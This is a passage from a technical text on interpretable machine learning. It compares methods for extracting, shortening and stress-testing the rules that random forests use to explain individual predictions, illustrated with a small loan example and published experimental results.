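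The rules are much less stable. In *SIRUS*, Bénard, Biau and colleagues (2019) measured this for methods that extract a short set of rules from data or from a forest. They trained each method ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the data each time, and compared the resulting lists in pairs. Their index is twice the number of shared rules divided by the combined length of the two lists, so identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0. This is a mild test, because any two runs shared eight ninths of their training rows.

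On the German credit data, a single decision tree scored 0.46. RuleFit and Node harvest, which extract rules from many trees, scored 0.24 and 0.48. Bénard and colleagues' method, SIRUS, keeps the rules that recur most often across a forest's trees. It scored 0.66, so two of its lists, which averaged about 20 rules, shared around 13. RuleFit and Node harvest also gave quite different lists when Bénard and colleagues ran them twice on the same data.

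These scores are inflated for all the methods because Bénard and colleagues first limited each numerical feature to ten possible thresholds. Without that step, two forests trained on independent samples would almost surely share no rules, because the exact midpoints between training values would differ. An exact comparison is arguably too strict. If a retrained Tree C splits at an income of 44 instead of 45, the rule counts as new, though it is practically the same.

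Longer rules are also harder to reproduce. With 100 features and ten thresholds each, Bénard and colleagues count about a thousand possible rules with one condition, a million with two and ten billion with three. Few three-condition rules recur, so SIRUS rarely keeps one. The active rules in a fully grown forest often have many more than three conditions, so an applicant's own list would probably score well below the short lists in these experiments.

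Later work has made extracted rule sets more stable without losing much accuracy. *MOSS* (Liu, 2025) compares three methods on a galaxy dataset, using each to extract nine rules from each of five training splits. The MOSS method weighs how often a rule recurs against its accuracy. Four of its rules appeared in all five sets, compared with two for SIRUS and none for RuleFit. On held-out data, MOSS explained 83% of the variation, SIRUS 74% and RuleFit 85%. Scores for single features are also unstable. *Local MDI+* (2025) reports that different runs of a model rank the features behind the same prediction differently.

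The list of active rules never stabilizes as the forest grows, because each new tree adds another rule. The share of trees that contain a given rule does stabilize, and SIRUS relies on this. Bénard and colleagues needed about ten times as many trees for a repeatable list as for good accuracy, or about 5,000 instead of 500. Whether the instability matters depends on what the applicant asks. If Z wants to know how the bank's forest reached its decision, the list from that forest is the right answer, and another seed's list describes a forest that the bank didn't use. If Z wants to know why a loan is reasonable with an income of 48 and a debt of 30, two lists with few rules in common can't both be good answers.

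## Shortening the list of active rules

Most methods for shortening the list of active rules first discard the rules that voted against the prediction. LionForests then keeps just enough of the agreeing rules to settle the vote and merges them into one. CHIRPS looks for conditions that many of the agreeing rules share, and Bellatrex picks up to three typical rules and gives each a weight. Other methods select rules with association-rule mining or with a logic solver that follows the user's preferences. Only LionForests is designed to guarantee the forest's prediction, and whether it succeeds depends on how the forest counts votes.

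### Keeping a quorum

*LionForests* (Mollas, Bassiliades and colleagues, 2019) starts from the fact that, with two classes and hard voting, a class wins once it has more than half the votes. The quorum is the smallest number of agreeing trees that decides the prediction, which is half the number of trees, rounded down, plus one. It is 51 for 100 trees and 2 for the loan forest.

Suppose 89 of 100 trees approve an applicant. The conditions of the active rules from any 51 of those trees can be merged into one rule that guarantees approval. Anyone who meets the merged conditions activates the same 51 rules, so a majority of trees approve even if the other 49 switch to different rules and all vote to deny.

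Applicant X, with an income of 48 and a debt of 20, has three approving rules, so there are three ways to choose a quorum of two.

| Trees kept | Merged rule for X |
|---|---|
| A and C | income above 45 and debt at most 35 |
| A and B | income above 38 and debt at most 25 |
| B and C | income above 45 and debt at most 25 |

All three rules are correct. For example, an applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 20 meets the second rule, and the forest approves by two votes to one because only Tree C denies. Merging the rules of B and C gives the same box as merging all three trees, so keeping only those two gains nothing. The other two rules are wider than the common box, but each covers applicants that the other leaves out, so neither is strictly better.

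A quorum rule can be stricter than necessary. For Y, who has an income of 70 and a debt of 27, Trees B and C give "income above 60 and debt above 25". But the forest approves everyone with an income above 60, whatever their debt. Tree B approves them all, using one rule for debts up to 25 and another for higher debts. LionForests doesn't find this wider region because it relies on a tree's vote only while the tree's rule stays the same. Logical solvers can find such regions.

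### Soft voting

The quorum argument fails under soft voting. Suppose X's active leaves have approval probabilities of 0.6 in Trees A and C and 0.9 in Tree B. The average is 0.7, so the forest approves. If X's debt rises to 30, X still satisfies the rule from A and C, but Tree B switches to its denying leaf. If the approval probability there is 0.1, the average drops to about 0.43 and the forest denies.

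To guarantee an approval under soft voting, the kept rules' approval probabilities must add up to more than half the number of trees, because every other tree could contribute 0. With 100 trees, 51 kept rules are enough only if their probabilities average more than 50/51, or about 0.98. If they average 0.8, 63 rules are needed. The ordinary quorum is therefore enough for fully grown trees with pure leaves, but often not for trees with a depth limit. The requirement is a little looser if each dropped tree is assumed to contribute the lowest approval probability among its leaves instead of 0.

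Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas (2021) recognised the problem in *Conclusive Local Interpretation Rules for Random Forests* because they used scikit-learn, which averages the trees' class probabilities instead of counting their votes. Their implementation adds a condition on the average probability of the predicted class. The condition probably mattered in their experiments, where no tree was more than ten levels deep and some forests required at least five or ten training instances per leaf.

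They used worst-case reasoning for forests that predict a number by averaging their trees. The user sets an allowed error. For each dropped tree, the method takes the leaf value farthest from the tree's current output, then checks how far the forest's average moves. This can understate the error because upward and downward moves cancel. Suppose two dropped trees in a forest of ten both predict 5, and one has leaves from 0 to 6 while the other has leaves from 4 to 10. The farthest values are 0 and 10, so the moves cancel and the calculated error is 0. But the trees could instead move to 6 and 10, which would raise the forest's prediction by 0.6. Adding up the largest upward moves and the largest downward moves separately would fix this.

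### How LionForests chooses which paths to keep

There are an enormous number of ways to choose 51 paths out of 89. Mollas and colleagues wanted the choice whose merged rule uses the fewest features, and they search for it with shortcuts. The method takes a forest and an instance and does the following:

1. It collects the paths of the trees that voted for the predicted class.
2. It builds up a list of features until at least a quorum of the paths test only features on the list, and it discards the other paths.
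3. It groups similar paths and keeps the largest groups until it has a quorum.
4. It removes paths at random until exactly a quorum remains.
5. It merges the remaining paths into one rule, in the same way as for a common box.

In the second step, association rules determine the order in which features join the list. An association rule is a statement such as "paths that test feature 4 also test features 1 and 3", and its confidence is the share of paths testing feature 4 that also test features 1 and 3. LionForests starts from the statements with the lowest confidence, because a feature that often appears without the others helps short paths to qualify. In an example from Mollas and colleagues (2019), five paths test features {1, 2, 4}, {1, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 4}, {3, 4} and {4}. With feature 4 on the list, one path qualifies. Adding feature 1 makes no difference, but then adding feature 3 raises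 the total to three, which is a quorum. Features 1, 2 and 4 would also have reached a quorum.

The third step needs a measure of similarity between paths. For each feature, two paths score 1 if neither tests it and 0 if only one does. If both test it, their score is the length of the overlap between their intervals divided by the total length the intervals span. The similarity is the average score over all features. For X, Trees A and C overlap on incomes from 45 to 100 out of a span from 38 to 100, which gives 55/62, and they score 0 on debt because Tree C doesn't test it, so their similarity is 0.44. The similarity is 0.36 for A and B and 0 for B and C, so A and C would be the natural pair to group.

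The 2019 experiments covered banknotes (1,372 cases, 4 features), heart disease (270 cases, 13 features) and incomes from a US census (48,842 people, 80 features after encoding), with forests of 500, 500 and 100 trees respectively. The full procedure removed 46% of the paths and 21% of the features on average. Random removal alone removed as many paths but only 3% of the features. Reaching the quorum is therefore easy, and nearly all the benefit for a reader comes from choosing the right paths.

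On one banknote, the merged rule from all the agreeing trees had four conditions, one of which required a measurement called curtosis to be between 1.82 and 2.13. The shortened rule had two conditions and widened the curtosis interval to between −1.60 and 17.93. Shortening helped less for one heart patient. The rule shrank from 13 conditions to nine, but it still required a resting blood pressure between 119.0 and 121.5 and a maximum heart rate between 128.0 and 133.5. A rule this narrow guarantees the prediction but applies to hardly anyone except that patient.

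### Votes with three or more classes

With more than two classes, the winner may have fewer than half the votes. In an example from Mollas and colleagues (2021), 100 trees cast 45 votes for red, 35 for blue and 20 for green. Fixing only the red votes is not enough, because all the green trees might switch to blue and give blue 55 votes. The method therefore fixes all the red and blue votes and 11 of the green ones. The nine free green trees could then raise blue to 44 at most, so red would still win.

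This means keeping 91 of the 100 paths, which barely shortens the list and is more than the guarantee requires. Fixing 67 votes is enough, made up of the 45 red ones, 11 blue and 11 green. The nine free green trees could then raise blue only to 44, and the 24 free blue trees could raise green only to 44, both short of red's 45. Either way, the merged rule must include conditions from trees that voted against the prediction, which makes it longer and narrower than a rule for two classes.

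### How long and how narrow the guaranteed rules are

The 2021 experiments compared LionForests with four kinds of shorter rule on eight datasets, mostly with forests of 500 or 1,000 trees. One kind came from Anchors, which searches for a short rule that keeps a model's prediction mostly unchanged when the other features are randomly changed. In these experiments, coverage is the share of tested instances that meet a rule's conditions, whatever their class. Precision is the share of those instances for which the rule's output is right.

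LionForests rules had 7.7 conditions on average, compared with 3.5 for Anchors and 2.5 for CHIRPS. Their coverage was only 1.3%, compared with 15% for Anchors and 30% for CHIRPS. They had perfect precision on every dataset where they covered any test instances, but on three datasets they covered none. With so few covered instances, the measured precision is weak evidence, and the quorum argument is a better reason to trust the rules.

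The precision that Mollas and colleagues report for Anchors (43%) and CHIRPS (55%) looks too low, since Anchors searches for rules with a precision of at least 95% by default. Mylonas, Bassiliades and colleagues (2022), in *Local Multi-Label Explanations for Random Forest*, compared the same three methods on four datasets in which each instance can have several labels. They measured a precision of 92% to 99% for Anchors and 76% to 94% for CHIRPS. LionForests again had 100%, but its rules covered only 1% to 5% of instances and were much longer. On a dataset from a survey about food trucks, the rules for all of a person's predicted labels had 42 conditions in total, compared with 9 for Anchors and 4 for CHIRPS. Anchors took 342 seconds per explanation on that dataset, and the other two took about ten.

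Short rules can be wrong without a reader noticing. In the 2021 experiments, the forest classified one banknote as fake. The CHIRPS rule was "variance above 0.23" and the Anchors rule was "variance above 0.42", while the LionForests rule also required curtosis, on a scale from −1 to 1, to be at least −0.62. When Mollas and colleagues changed only the curtosis to −1, the forest classified the banknote as real, although its variance still satisfied both short rules.

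### Conditions that recur across the majority

*CHIRPS* (Hatwell, Gaber and Azad, 2020) produces a rule that has no guarantee but is shorter and covers more people. Given the forest, the instance and the training data, the method collects the paths of the trees that voted for the winning class and breaks them into single conditions. Because thresholds differ slightly from tree to tree, it sorts the thresholds for each feature and direction into four or eight bins and gives all the thresholds in a bin the same value. It then finds the conditions and combinations of conditions that occur in at least 10% or 20% of the paths.

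The method ranks these combinations by a score. Depending on the settings, it can give higher scores to combinations that occur often, that are long, or that pick out training instances with an unusual mix of classes. It then goes down the ranking and adds a combination to the rule only if this makes the rule more reliable on the training data. Finally, it drops any condition whose reversal makes little difference.

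CHIRPS measures a rule's reliability as c/(n + K), where n is the number of training instances the rule covers, c is the number of those to which the forest gives the predicted class, and K is the number of classes. Hatwell and colleagues call this measure stability. CHIRPS uses it instead of precision, c/n, because a rule that covers one person automatically has a precision of 100%. With two classes, a rule that is right for 20 of the 21 people it covers has a stability of 20/23, or 0.87. Adding a condition that narrows the rule to one person would raise precision from 95% to 100% but lower stability to 1/3, so CHIRPS leaves that condition out.

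Sorting thresholds into bins can produce rules that don't match the trees. X's paths contain "income above 38" and "income above 45", and also "debt at most 35" and "debt at most 25". If each pair falls into one bin and is replaced by its midpoint, the rule becomes "income above 41.5 and debt at most 30, approve". No tree uses either threshold. An applicant with an income of 42 and a debt of 28 meets both conditions, but Trees B and C deny the loan.

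For one person in the census data, the forest predicted an income of at most $50,000. The rule CHIRPS gave for this prediction required low capital gains, an education score below 11, and not being a husband. The rule covered 39% of past cases, and the forest made the same prediction for 97% of those, which is the rule's precision. Reversing the condition on capital gains lowered the precision by 81 percentage points.

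In another example, which used data on people released from prison in North Carolina, the forest predicted that one person would reoffend. The rule for this prediction had a single condition, that the person was not white. Hatwell and colleagues took this to show that race was the deciding factor. But the rule's precision was only 50%, so the forest gave the opposite prediction to half the people who met the condition. The vote was also nearly tied, with a margin of 2.7%. The rule is a good reason to check how the forest uses race, but it is poor evidence of why this person got this prediction.

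Hatwell and colleagues tested CHIRPS on nine datasets, including census, bank marketing and credit data, with forests of 400 to 1,600 trees. The rules had a precision of 91% to 99% on unseen data and covered 4% to 54% of instances. CHIRPS ranked significantly above every competing method for stability on five of the datasets. An explanation took 0.3 to 47 seconds on average, depending on the dataset.

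Three of the competing methods produce one simplified model for all instances, so their output can differ from the forest's. Their fidelity, the share of instances on which they agree with the forest, ranged from 73% to 99%. For the larger datasets, Hatwell and colleagues had to restrict these methods' search, and in some cases shrink the forest, to keep the programs from crashing. CHIRPS and Anchors had 100% fidelity on every dataset, but only because their rules always name the class that the forest predicts, so the figure doesn't measure whether a rule's conditions lead to that class.

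### Association rules for whole forests

Boström, Gurung and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Random Forest Predictions with Association Rules*, had earlier mined paths from the whole forest instead of only the paths of one instance. Their program finds a set of rules in advance and looks up which apply to a new instance. It treats the conditions and class of each path as a set of items. It then looks for rules of the form "these conditions, therefore this class" that have enough confidence and enough support, meaning that the items occur together often enough. It keeps only the rules that are the best available for at least one training instance.

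A mined rule applies to a new instance if the trees tested all its conditions while routing the instance to their leaves. This is stricter than requiring only that the conditions be true of the instance. If several rules match the forest's prediction, they serve as alternative explanations.

Boström and colleagues compared four ways of building the baskets on eight small datasets, each split evenly between training and testing, with forests of 100 trees. The results below are averages over all datasets and settings.

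| Contents of one basket | Instances with no applicable rule | Instances with a conflicting rule | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The path to one leaf | 27% | 11% | 84 |
| One tree's path for one training instance | 22% | 18% | 221 |
| All trees' paths for one training instance | 34% | 7% | 5 |
| Only the agreeing trees' paths for one training instance | 34% | 5% | 5 |

Leaving out the dissenting trees slightly reduced the conflicts but left as many instances unexplained. In every version, at least a fifth of the instances on average got no explanation. The preparation also loses information, because the program divides each numerical feature into ten intervals before the forest is grown and deletes every condition of the form "not in this interval".

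The method works well when a few clear patterns determine the class. On tic-tac-toe boards, the forest had more than 9,000 leaves, but the program recovered all eight rules for three crosses in a row. It also found some false rules for boards without a winning line of crosses, because those boards include draws, which no simple pattern describes.

Gurung, Lindgren and Boström (2020), in *An Interactive Visual Tool to Enhance Understanding of Random Forest Predictions*, later used a different method to get one short rule. Their program selects the training examples that share leaves with the instance, gives more weight to those that share more, and fits a small tree to the forest's predictions for them. For one patient, the rule was that a glucose level above 156 led to a prediction of diabetes. The method fails when the forest predicts the same class for all these neighbours, because the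 tree then has no classes to separate.

### One representative per cluster

Dedja, Nakano and colleagues (2022), in *BELLATREX*, present whole rules from the forest instead of building a new one. Their method takes a forest and an instance and does the following:

1. It keeps the 20, 50 or 80 trees whose outputs are closest to the forest's output.
2. It turns each remaining active rule into a vector with one number per feature.
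3. It compresses the vectors to two or five dimensions with principal component analysis, a standard way of keeping the directions in which data vary most, or leaves them as they are.
4. It sorts the vectors into one, two or three clusters and selects the rule nearest the centre of each cluster.
5. It weights each selected rule by its cluster's share of the remaining rules and predicts the weighted average of their outputs.

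The simplest vector counts how often the path tests each feature. With income first and debt second, X's rules in Trees A, B and C become (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0). A refined version weights each test by the share of training instances that reach it, so tests near the root count for more. Neither version records thresholds, directions or outputs, so "income above 45, approve" and "income at most 45, deny" both become (1, 0). The clusters therefore group rules that test the same features, regardless of their outputs.

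Suppose the clusters contain 30, 15 and 5 of 50 rules, and their representatives have approval probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2. The final prediction is the weighted average, 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.71. If the forest's own probability is 0.74, the fidelity, which Dedja and colleagues define as 1 minus the difference, is 0.97. The program tries all 27 combinations of settings for each instance and keeps the one with the highest fidelity. The summary and the forest can still predict different classes when fidelity is high. For example, a forest probability of 0.52 and a summary probability of 0.48 give a fidelity of 0.96.

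The first step tends to remove dissenting rules. Suppose all the leaves are pure and 60 of 100 trees approve, so the forest's probability is 0.6. Approving leaves output 1, which is 0.4 away, and denying leaves output 0, which is 0.6 away. If the program keeps the 50 closest trees, they all approve, and the summary predicts 1.0. Only the setting of 80 trees keeps any denying trees. Bellatrex is therefore better suited to forests with mixed leaves. Dedja and colleagues did not split nodes with fewer than five instances, so some of their leaves are mixed.

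They tested the method on 89 datasets with forests of 100 trees. For the 24 datasets with two classes, they measured accuracy with AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Model | Average AUROC | Conditions shown per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Full forest | 0.855 | not counted |
| Bellatrex | 0.847 | 8.6 |
| SIRUS | 0.816 | 11.8 |
| Single tree | 0.778 | 4.4 |
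| Forest as small as the Bellatrex selection | 0.758 | 9.0 |

Bellatrex showed an average of 1.7 rules, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from the full forest's. With both the first step and the compression removed, its AUROC fell to 0.821. On data where each instance can have several labels, it scored lower than the forest (0.789 against 0.847), and its explanations averaged 63 conditions.

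The comparison with SIRUS and the single tree favours Bellatrex, because Bellatrex uses the full forest's prediction to select rules for each instance, while the other two predict without it. The results show that one or two rules from a forest can usually reproduce its output. But with a hundred rules to choose from, some will come close by chance, so a representative rule may match the forest's output without using the features that mattered in most of the trees.

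When Bellatrex shows two or three rules, no single one of them accounts for the prediction, as with the pooled rules in RCProb.

### Letting the user set the criteria

Takemura and Inoue select rules with answer set programming, in which the user writes facts and requirements and a solver finds the combinations of choices that satisfy them all. The facts describe each candidate rule's conditions, output and performance on the training data. To explain a single prediction, the candidates are limited to the rules active for that instance. The user can add requirements, such as a maximum number of rules, and preferences, such as fewer conditions.

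For Applicant Z, with an income of 48 and a debt of 30, the rules returned depend on the user's preferences. Trees A and C approve and Tree B denies. If the user wants one rule that matches the forest's prediction and has as few conditions as possible, the solver returns Tree C's rule, "income above 45, approve". Suppose 90% of the applicants in Tree A's leaf were approved, compared with 80% in Tree C's. If the user instead wants the matching rule with the highest certainty, the solver returns Tree A's rule, "income above 38 and debt at most 35, approve". If the user also asks for the strongest rule against the prediction, the solver adds Tree B's rule.

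The selected rules come from the forest itself, but satisfying them doesn't guarantee its prediction. An applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 40 satisfies Tree C's rule, yet the forest denies the loan by two votes to one. To get a guarantee, a user could require a quorum of agreeing rules and ask for the fewest features. The solver would then look for an exact solution to the problem that LionForests solves with heuristics, though the search might take much longer in a large forest.

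Even an exact solution may not be unique. Every pair of X's rules tests both income and debt, so the pairs tie on the number of features. Also preferring the largest region would break the tie in favor of Trees A and C, whose merged rule covers an area of 55 × 35 = 1,925, compared with 1,550 for A and B and 1,375 for B and C.

### What each method gives up

The methods differ in whether the shortened list still guarantees the forest's prediction, how they treat rules that predict a different outcome, and whether the shortened list is unique.

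| Method | Guarantees the prediction | Dissenting rules | Why the answer may not be unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| LionForests | Yes, under hard voting | Dropped with two classes | Many quorums, some random removal |
| CHIRPS | No | Dropped | Depends on bins and minimum frequency |
| Association rules | No | May appear as conflicting rules | Several rules may apply, or none |
| Bellatrex | No | Mostly dropped | Depends on the clusters |
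| Answer set programming | Only if the user requires a quorum | Up to the user | Depends on the user's preferences |

The lack of a unique answer matters most when someone reads the limits of a rule as the point where the decision changes. Suppose the bank gives X the rule "income above 45 and debt at most 35". Trees A and B would still approve X at an income of 42, but X may think that a drop to 42 would lead to a denial. The other quorum rule, "income above 38 and debt at most 25", covers this case, but X could wrongly conclude from it that a debt of 30 would be a problem. The prediction cannot change within the limits of a guaranteed rule, and it may or may not change outside them.

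A shortened list without dissenting rules hides how close the vote was, as the direct reason does. Mollas and colleagues (2019) noticed that shortening can also make a prediction look less reliable than it is. If LionForests cuts 89 agreeing paths to 51, for example, the explanation appears to rest on a bare majority. They suggested letting the user keep a larger share of the paths, but this makes the rule longer and narrower again. It is simpler to print the vote count beside the rule, much as CHIRPS does with its vote margin.

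## How far a feature must move before a different rule applies

The rule-switch distance is the smallest change to an applicant's features after which a given tree applies a different rule. A forest of 100 trees therefore has 100 rule-switch distances for each applicant. Researchers also use "sensitivity" for a property of a whole model. For example, *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) counts the regions of the input space in which a small change to some features can cause a misclassification.

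### Moving one feature

If only one feature changes, a tree keeps its active rule as long as the value stays inside that rule's interval for the feature. Applicant X has an income of 48 and a debt of 20. Tree C switches rules once the income falls by 3. Tree B switches once the debt rises by slightly more than 5, and no change in income alone switches it. Tree A switches if the income falls by 10 or the debt rises by slightly more than 15, so its rule-switch distance is 10.

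Values equal to a threshold go left, so an income of 45 is enough to move X to Tree C's other leaf, but a debt of 25 leaves X in the same leaf of Tree B. If the bank records debt in whole units, the smallest rise in debt that moves X to a different leaf of Tree B is 6.

The shortest way out of a box is through its nearest side, which requires changing only one feature. A tree's rule-switch distance is therefore the gap between the applicant and the nearest limit of the active rule, and a program can find it without looking at the tree's other rules. The smallest of these distances across all trees is the gap to the nearest side of the common box. For X, this gap is 3.

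### Thresholds off the active path

A feature must cross a limit of the applicant's common box before any tree changes its rule, and the forest's nearest threshold for that feature may not be such a limit. The loan forest has income thresholds of 38, 45 and 60, and X's income is 12 below the highest. But 60 is not a limit of X's common box, so X's income can rise by any amount without any tree changing its rule. If X's debt rose to 26, the income threshold of 60 would separate denial from approval in Tree B.

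The conditions on the active path can also be misleading. Alvarez (2004), in *Explaining the result of a Decision Tree to the End-User*, pointed out that a case can stop satisfying a test on its path and still get the same class, and that the nearest boundary between classes may involve a feature the path never tests. For example, Tree B approves Applicant W, who has an income of 70 and a debt of 20, because the debt is at most 25. It doesn't test W's income on this path, but it would deny W only if the debt rose above 25 and the income fell to 60 or less.

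In a tree whose splits each test one feature, changing a feature missing from the path can affect the class only if a feature on the path also changes, as with W's income. Alvarez slightly overstates the effect in writing that a small change in such a feature can change the class.

### The distance to another rule's box

The nearest rule with a different output is the one whose box is closest to the applicant, and reaching that box can require changing several features at once. For each feature, the gap is the distance from the applicant's value to the nearest end of the rule's interval, or 0 if the value is already inside the interval or the rule doesn't test the feature. W's gaps to Tree B's denying rule are 5 for debt and 10 for income, so the nearest point of the box is the corner at an income of 60 and a debt just above 25.

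The gaps can be combined into one distance in several ways. For W, their sum is 15, the straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of their squares) is about 11.2, and the largest single gap is 10. The choice of distance can change which rule is nearest. If one rule needs two changes of 6 and another needs one change of 10, the second is nearer by the sum (10 against 12), but the first is nearer by straight-line distance (8.5 against 10).

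*On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Stumps and Trees* (2020) covers all these distances and shows that the calculation for one box takes time proportional to the number of features. A program can therefore check every leaf of a tree and get an exact answer. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) gives an algorithm that does this in a single pass through the tree, since a node's box differs from its parent's in only one interval. A forest of 100 trees of height 10 has up to 102,400 rules, and checking them all requires calculating only about a million gaps.

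### The ExMatrix smallest-change formula

Alvarez's method measures the distance from a case to every leaf of another class and keeps the nearest. ExMatrix applies the same idea to each tree of a forest. Let x be the instance's value for a feature, and let a and b be the limits of a candidate rule's interval for it. If x is outside the interval, the range-normalised gap, as Popolin Neto defines it, is

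min(|a − x|, |b − x|) / (largest training value − smallest training value).

Otherwise the gap is 0. ExMatrix adds the gaps over all features. For each tree, it then picks the rule with the smallest total among those whose class differs from the active rule's class.

Both features in the loan forest range from 0 to 100, so the formula divides every gap by 100. The table gives the results for X and for Applicant Y, who has an income of 70 and a debt of 27.

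| Applicant | Tree | Nearest other rule | Nearest rule with the opposite output |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | A | income to 38 (0.10) | income to 38 (0.10) |
| X | B | debt just above 25 (0.05) | debt just above 25 (0.05) |
| X | C | income to 45 (0.03) | income to 45 (0.03) |
| Y | A | debt just above 35 (0.08) | debt just above 35 (0.08) |
| Y | B | debt to 25 (0.02) | income to 60 (0.10) |
| Y | C | income to 45 (0.25) | income to 45 (0.25) |

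For X, the nearest other rule always has the opposite output. For Y, Tree B's nearest switch is only 0.02 away, but it leads to the rule "debt at most 25, approve", so Tree B still approves. The nearest denial is five times as far away, so reporting only rule-switch distances would make Tree B's approval of Y look more fragile than it is. The ExMatrix formula avoids this by skipping rules with the same class. Under soft voting, though, a same-class switch may still matter, since the two approving leaves could have approval probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6.

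Alvarez's example with real data has the same pattern. A tree trained on the Pima diabetes data has a leaf that predicts no diabetes for people with a glucose concentration of at most 127.5, a body mass index above 26.3 and an age of at most 28.5. One patient in this leaf is 27 and has a glucose concentration of 90. If only the patient's age rises above 28.5, they move to another leaf that also predicts no diabetes. The nearest leaf that predicts diabetes requires an age above 28.5, a glucose concentration above 94.5 and a family history score above 0.546, although the active path doesn't test family history.

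Both patients have the same active rule, with the same coverage and certainty, but the first is 0.038 from the nearest diabetes leaf and the second is 0.123, in straight-line distance after range normalisation. The tree's prediction for the closer patient was wrong, as Alvarez noted in *Sensitivity Analysis of the Result in Binary Decision Trees* (2004). Two patients are too few to show that closeness predicts error, but the example shows that the distance adds information missing from the rule's coverage and certainty.

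The nearest boundary also usually takes few thresholds to describe. Across six trees trained on three datasets, Alvarez found that the active path had 2.3 to 5.5 tests on average, while the nearest change of class crossed only 1.2 to 1.8 thresholds.

With more than two classes, a program can list the nearest rule for each class. Popolin Neto did this for a tree that estimates the concentration of phytic acid in a sample from a sensor's capacitance at three frequencies. For one sample, the capacitance at 1 Hz was 532.82 nanofarads and the tree predicted a concentration of 10⁻⁵ M. If the capacitance had been 509.96 nanofarads, about 4% lower, the tree would have predicted 10⁻⁴ M, which is ten times higher. This distance shows how large a measurement error would change the prediction, which is probably more useful to a chemist than advice on how to change the sample.

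### How the scale affects the distance

Range normalisation makes the result independent of units, such as whether the bank records income in euros or thousands of euros. But the result does depend on the most extreme training values. If one past applicant had an income of 1,000 and the trees stayed the same, Tree A's nearest denying rule for Y would change from the one that requires a debt above 35, at a distance of 0.08, to "income at most 38", at 32/1,000 = 0.032.

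Placeholder values cause the same problem. *Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection* (Collaris, Vink and van Wijk, 2018) describes an insurance dataset in which numbers such as 9999 stood for missing entries. These produced conditions such as a sickness duration of less than 50 years, which only separated real values from placeholders. The placeholders would also stretch the feature's range, making any realistic change look tiny by comparison.

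Dividing by the standard deviation instead of the range reduces the influence of a single extreme value, but it can also change which boundary point is nearest. When Alvarez compared the two scales, the nearest point differed for only 2% to 3% of cases in the diabetes data, but for up to 20% in a smaller wine dataset. The range also depends on which rows are used to calculate it. Popolin Neto's formula uses the training data, while the iris example on PyPI passes the whole dataset to the program, including the test flowers.

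Counting how many features must change avoids the question of scale. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) uses such a count for a forest's overall decision. But a count can't rank changes by size. Each of X's three trees can switch rules after a change in one feature, so all three would score 1, whether the income has to fall by 3 or by 10.

### Features that don't move freely

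The formula treats every feature as a number that can take any value. A yes-or-no feature stored as 0 or 1 has its threshold at 0.5, so its gap is always 0.5, even though the value can only change by 1. Suppose occupation has a column for each category, and an applicant works in sales. The same change of job, from sales to teaching, has a gap of 0.5 if the rule tests only the teaching column, but 1 if it also requires the sales column to be 0. Numbered categories have a similar problem. If employment codes run from 1 to 5, going from code 2 to "above 2.5" counts as 0.125, although the next code, 3, is 0.25 away.

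Alvarez considered non-numerical data the main limit of the method, which needs a way to measure distance, and suggested using costs instead. For example, a bank could directly set the cost of changing jobs. The distance then depends on someone's judgement, but so does the choice of 0 and 1.

The filled-in limits of ExMatrix intervals can also distort the distance. Suppose an applicant has an income of 120, above the training maximum of 100, and a debt of 30. Tree A approves the applicant but would deny if the debt rose by slightly more than 5. ExMatrix writes the income interval of that denying rule as 38 to 100, so the formula adds a gap of 0.20 for income and gives 0.25 instead of 0.05. Again, treating the missing upper limit as infinite fixes this.

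Some features can't change independently. If the bank also used the ratio of debt to income, a fall in X's income from 48 to 46 would raise the ratio from about 0.417 to 0.435. A tree with a threshold at a ratio of 0.43 would switch before Tree C did, but a calculation that changed income and held the ratio fixed would miss this. A program can recalculate ratios after each change, but features with a looser connection, such as age and years of employment, would need a model of how one affects the other.

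Other features can't change, or can change in only one direction. Alvarez let the user freeze a feature, forbid a change in one direction (such as a decrease in age) or give some changes a higher penalty. When Alvarez froze the family history score in the diabetes example, the nearest reachable leaf that predicted diabetes required a glucose concentration above 127.5. The first patient had a concentration of 90 and the second 93, so the second patient was now slightly closer. The choice of allowed changes can therefore affect which of two people is closer to a different prediction.

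### A loan example and what it establishes

Popolin Neto illustrates the smallest changes with an invented bank manager and the German credit data. The forest has 32 trees with a depth of at most six. It denies a customer's application with a probability of 65%, and the active rules suggest that this is mainly because the customer has been in the current job for less than a year. The list of smallest changes shows that many trees would approve a smaller or shorter loan. The manager therefore suggests cutting the amount from $1,207 to $867 and the number of instalments from 24 to 15, and the forest approves the revised application.

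The evidence for the approval is the forest's prediction on the revised application. The manager used the smallest changes only to choose which features to try, and Popolin Neto describes them as supporting "hypotheses (not answers)". The manager found one pair of cuts that works, but the example doesn't show that the customer has to accept both, or that a smaller cut in the amount, such as one to $1,000, would fail.

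The smallest change that makes a different rule apply in one tree may not change the forest's prediction. If X's income falls to 45, Tree C predicts denial, but Trees A and B still predict approval, so the forest does too. The smallest change that flips the forest's prediction has to be computed separately, which is much harder.

A change that wins one tree's vote can lose another's. Tolomei, Haines and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretable Predictions of Tree-based Ensembles via Actionable Feature Tweaking*, point out that adjusting an instance to suit one tree guarantees only that tree's output, so their method runs the whole forest again on every adjusted instance. Suppose one tree approves loans of at most 12 months and another approves loans of more than 20 months. For a 24-month loan, the first tree denies and the second approves. Cutting the loan to 12 months reverses both votes and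 leaves the total the same. Both trees deny a 16-month loan. Each would approve a nearby length, but no length satisfies both. Such conflicts can't happen in the loan forest, where a higher income or a lower debt never turns an approval into a denial, but ordinary training doesn't rule them out.

The list can also mix changes that would weaken the prediction with changes that would strengthen it. Applicant Z has an income of 48 and a debt of 30, and the forest approves by two votes to one. Tree B denies Z, and its smallest change, a fall in debt of 5, would make the vote unanimous. Tree A approves Z, and its smallest change, a rise in debt of just over 5, would make it deny. In Popolin Neto's iris example, the forest gives one flower a 72% probability of being versicolor, and the smallest change in the list would switch one tree's vote from virginica to versicolor.

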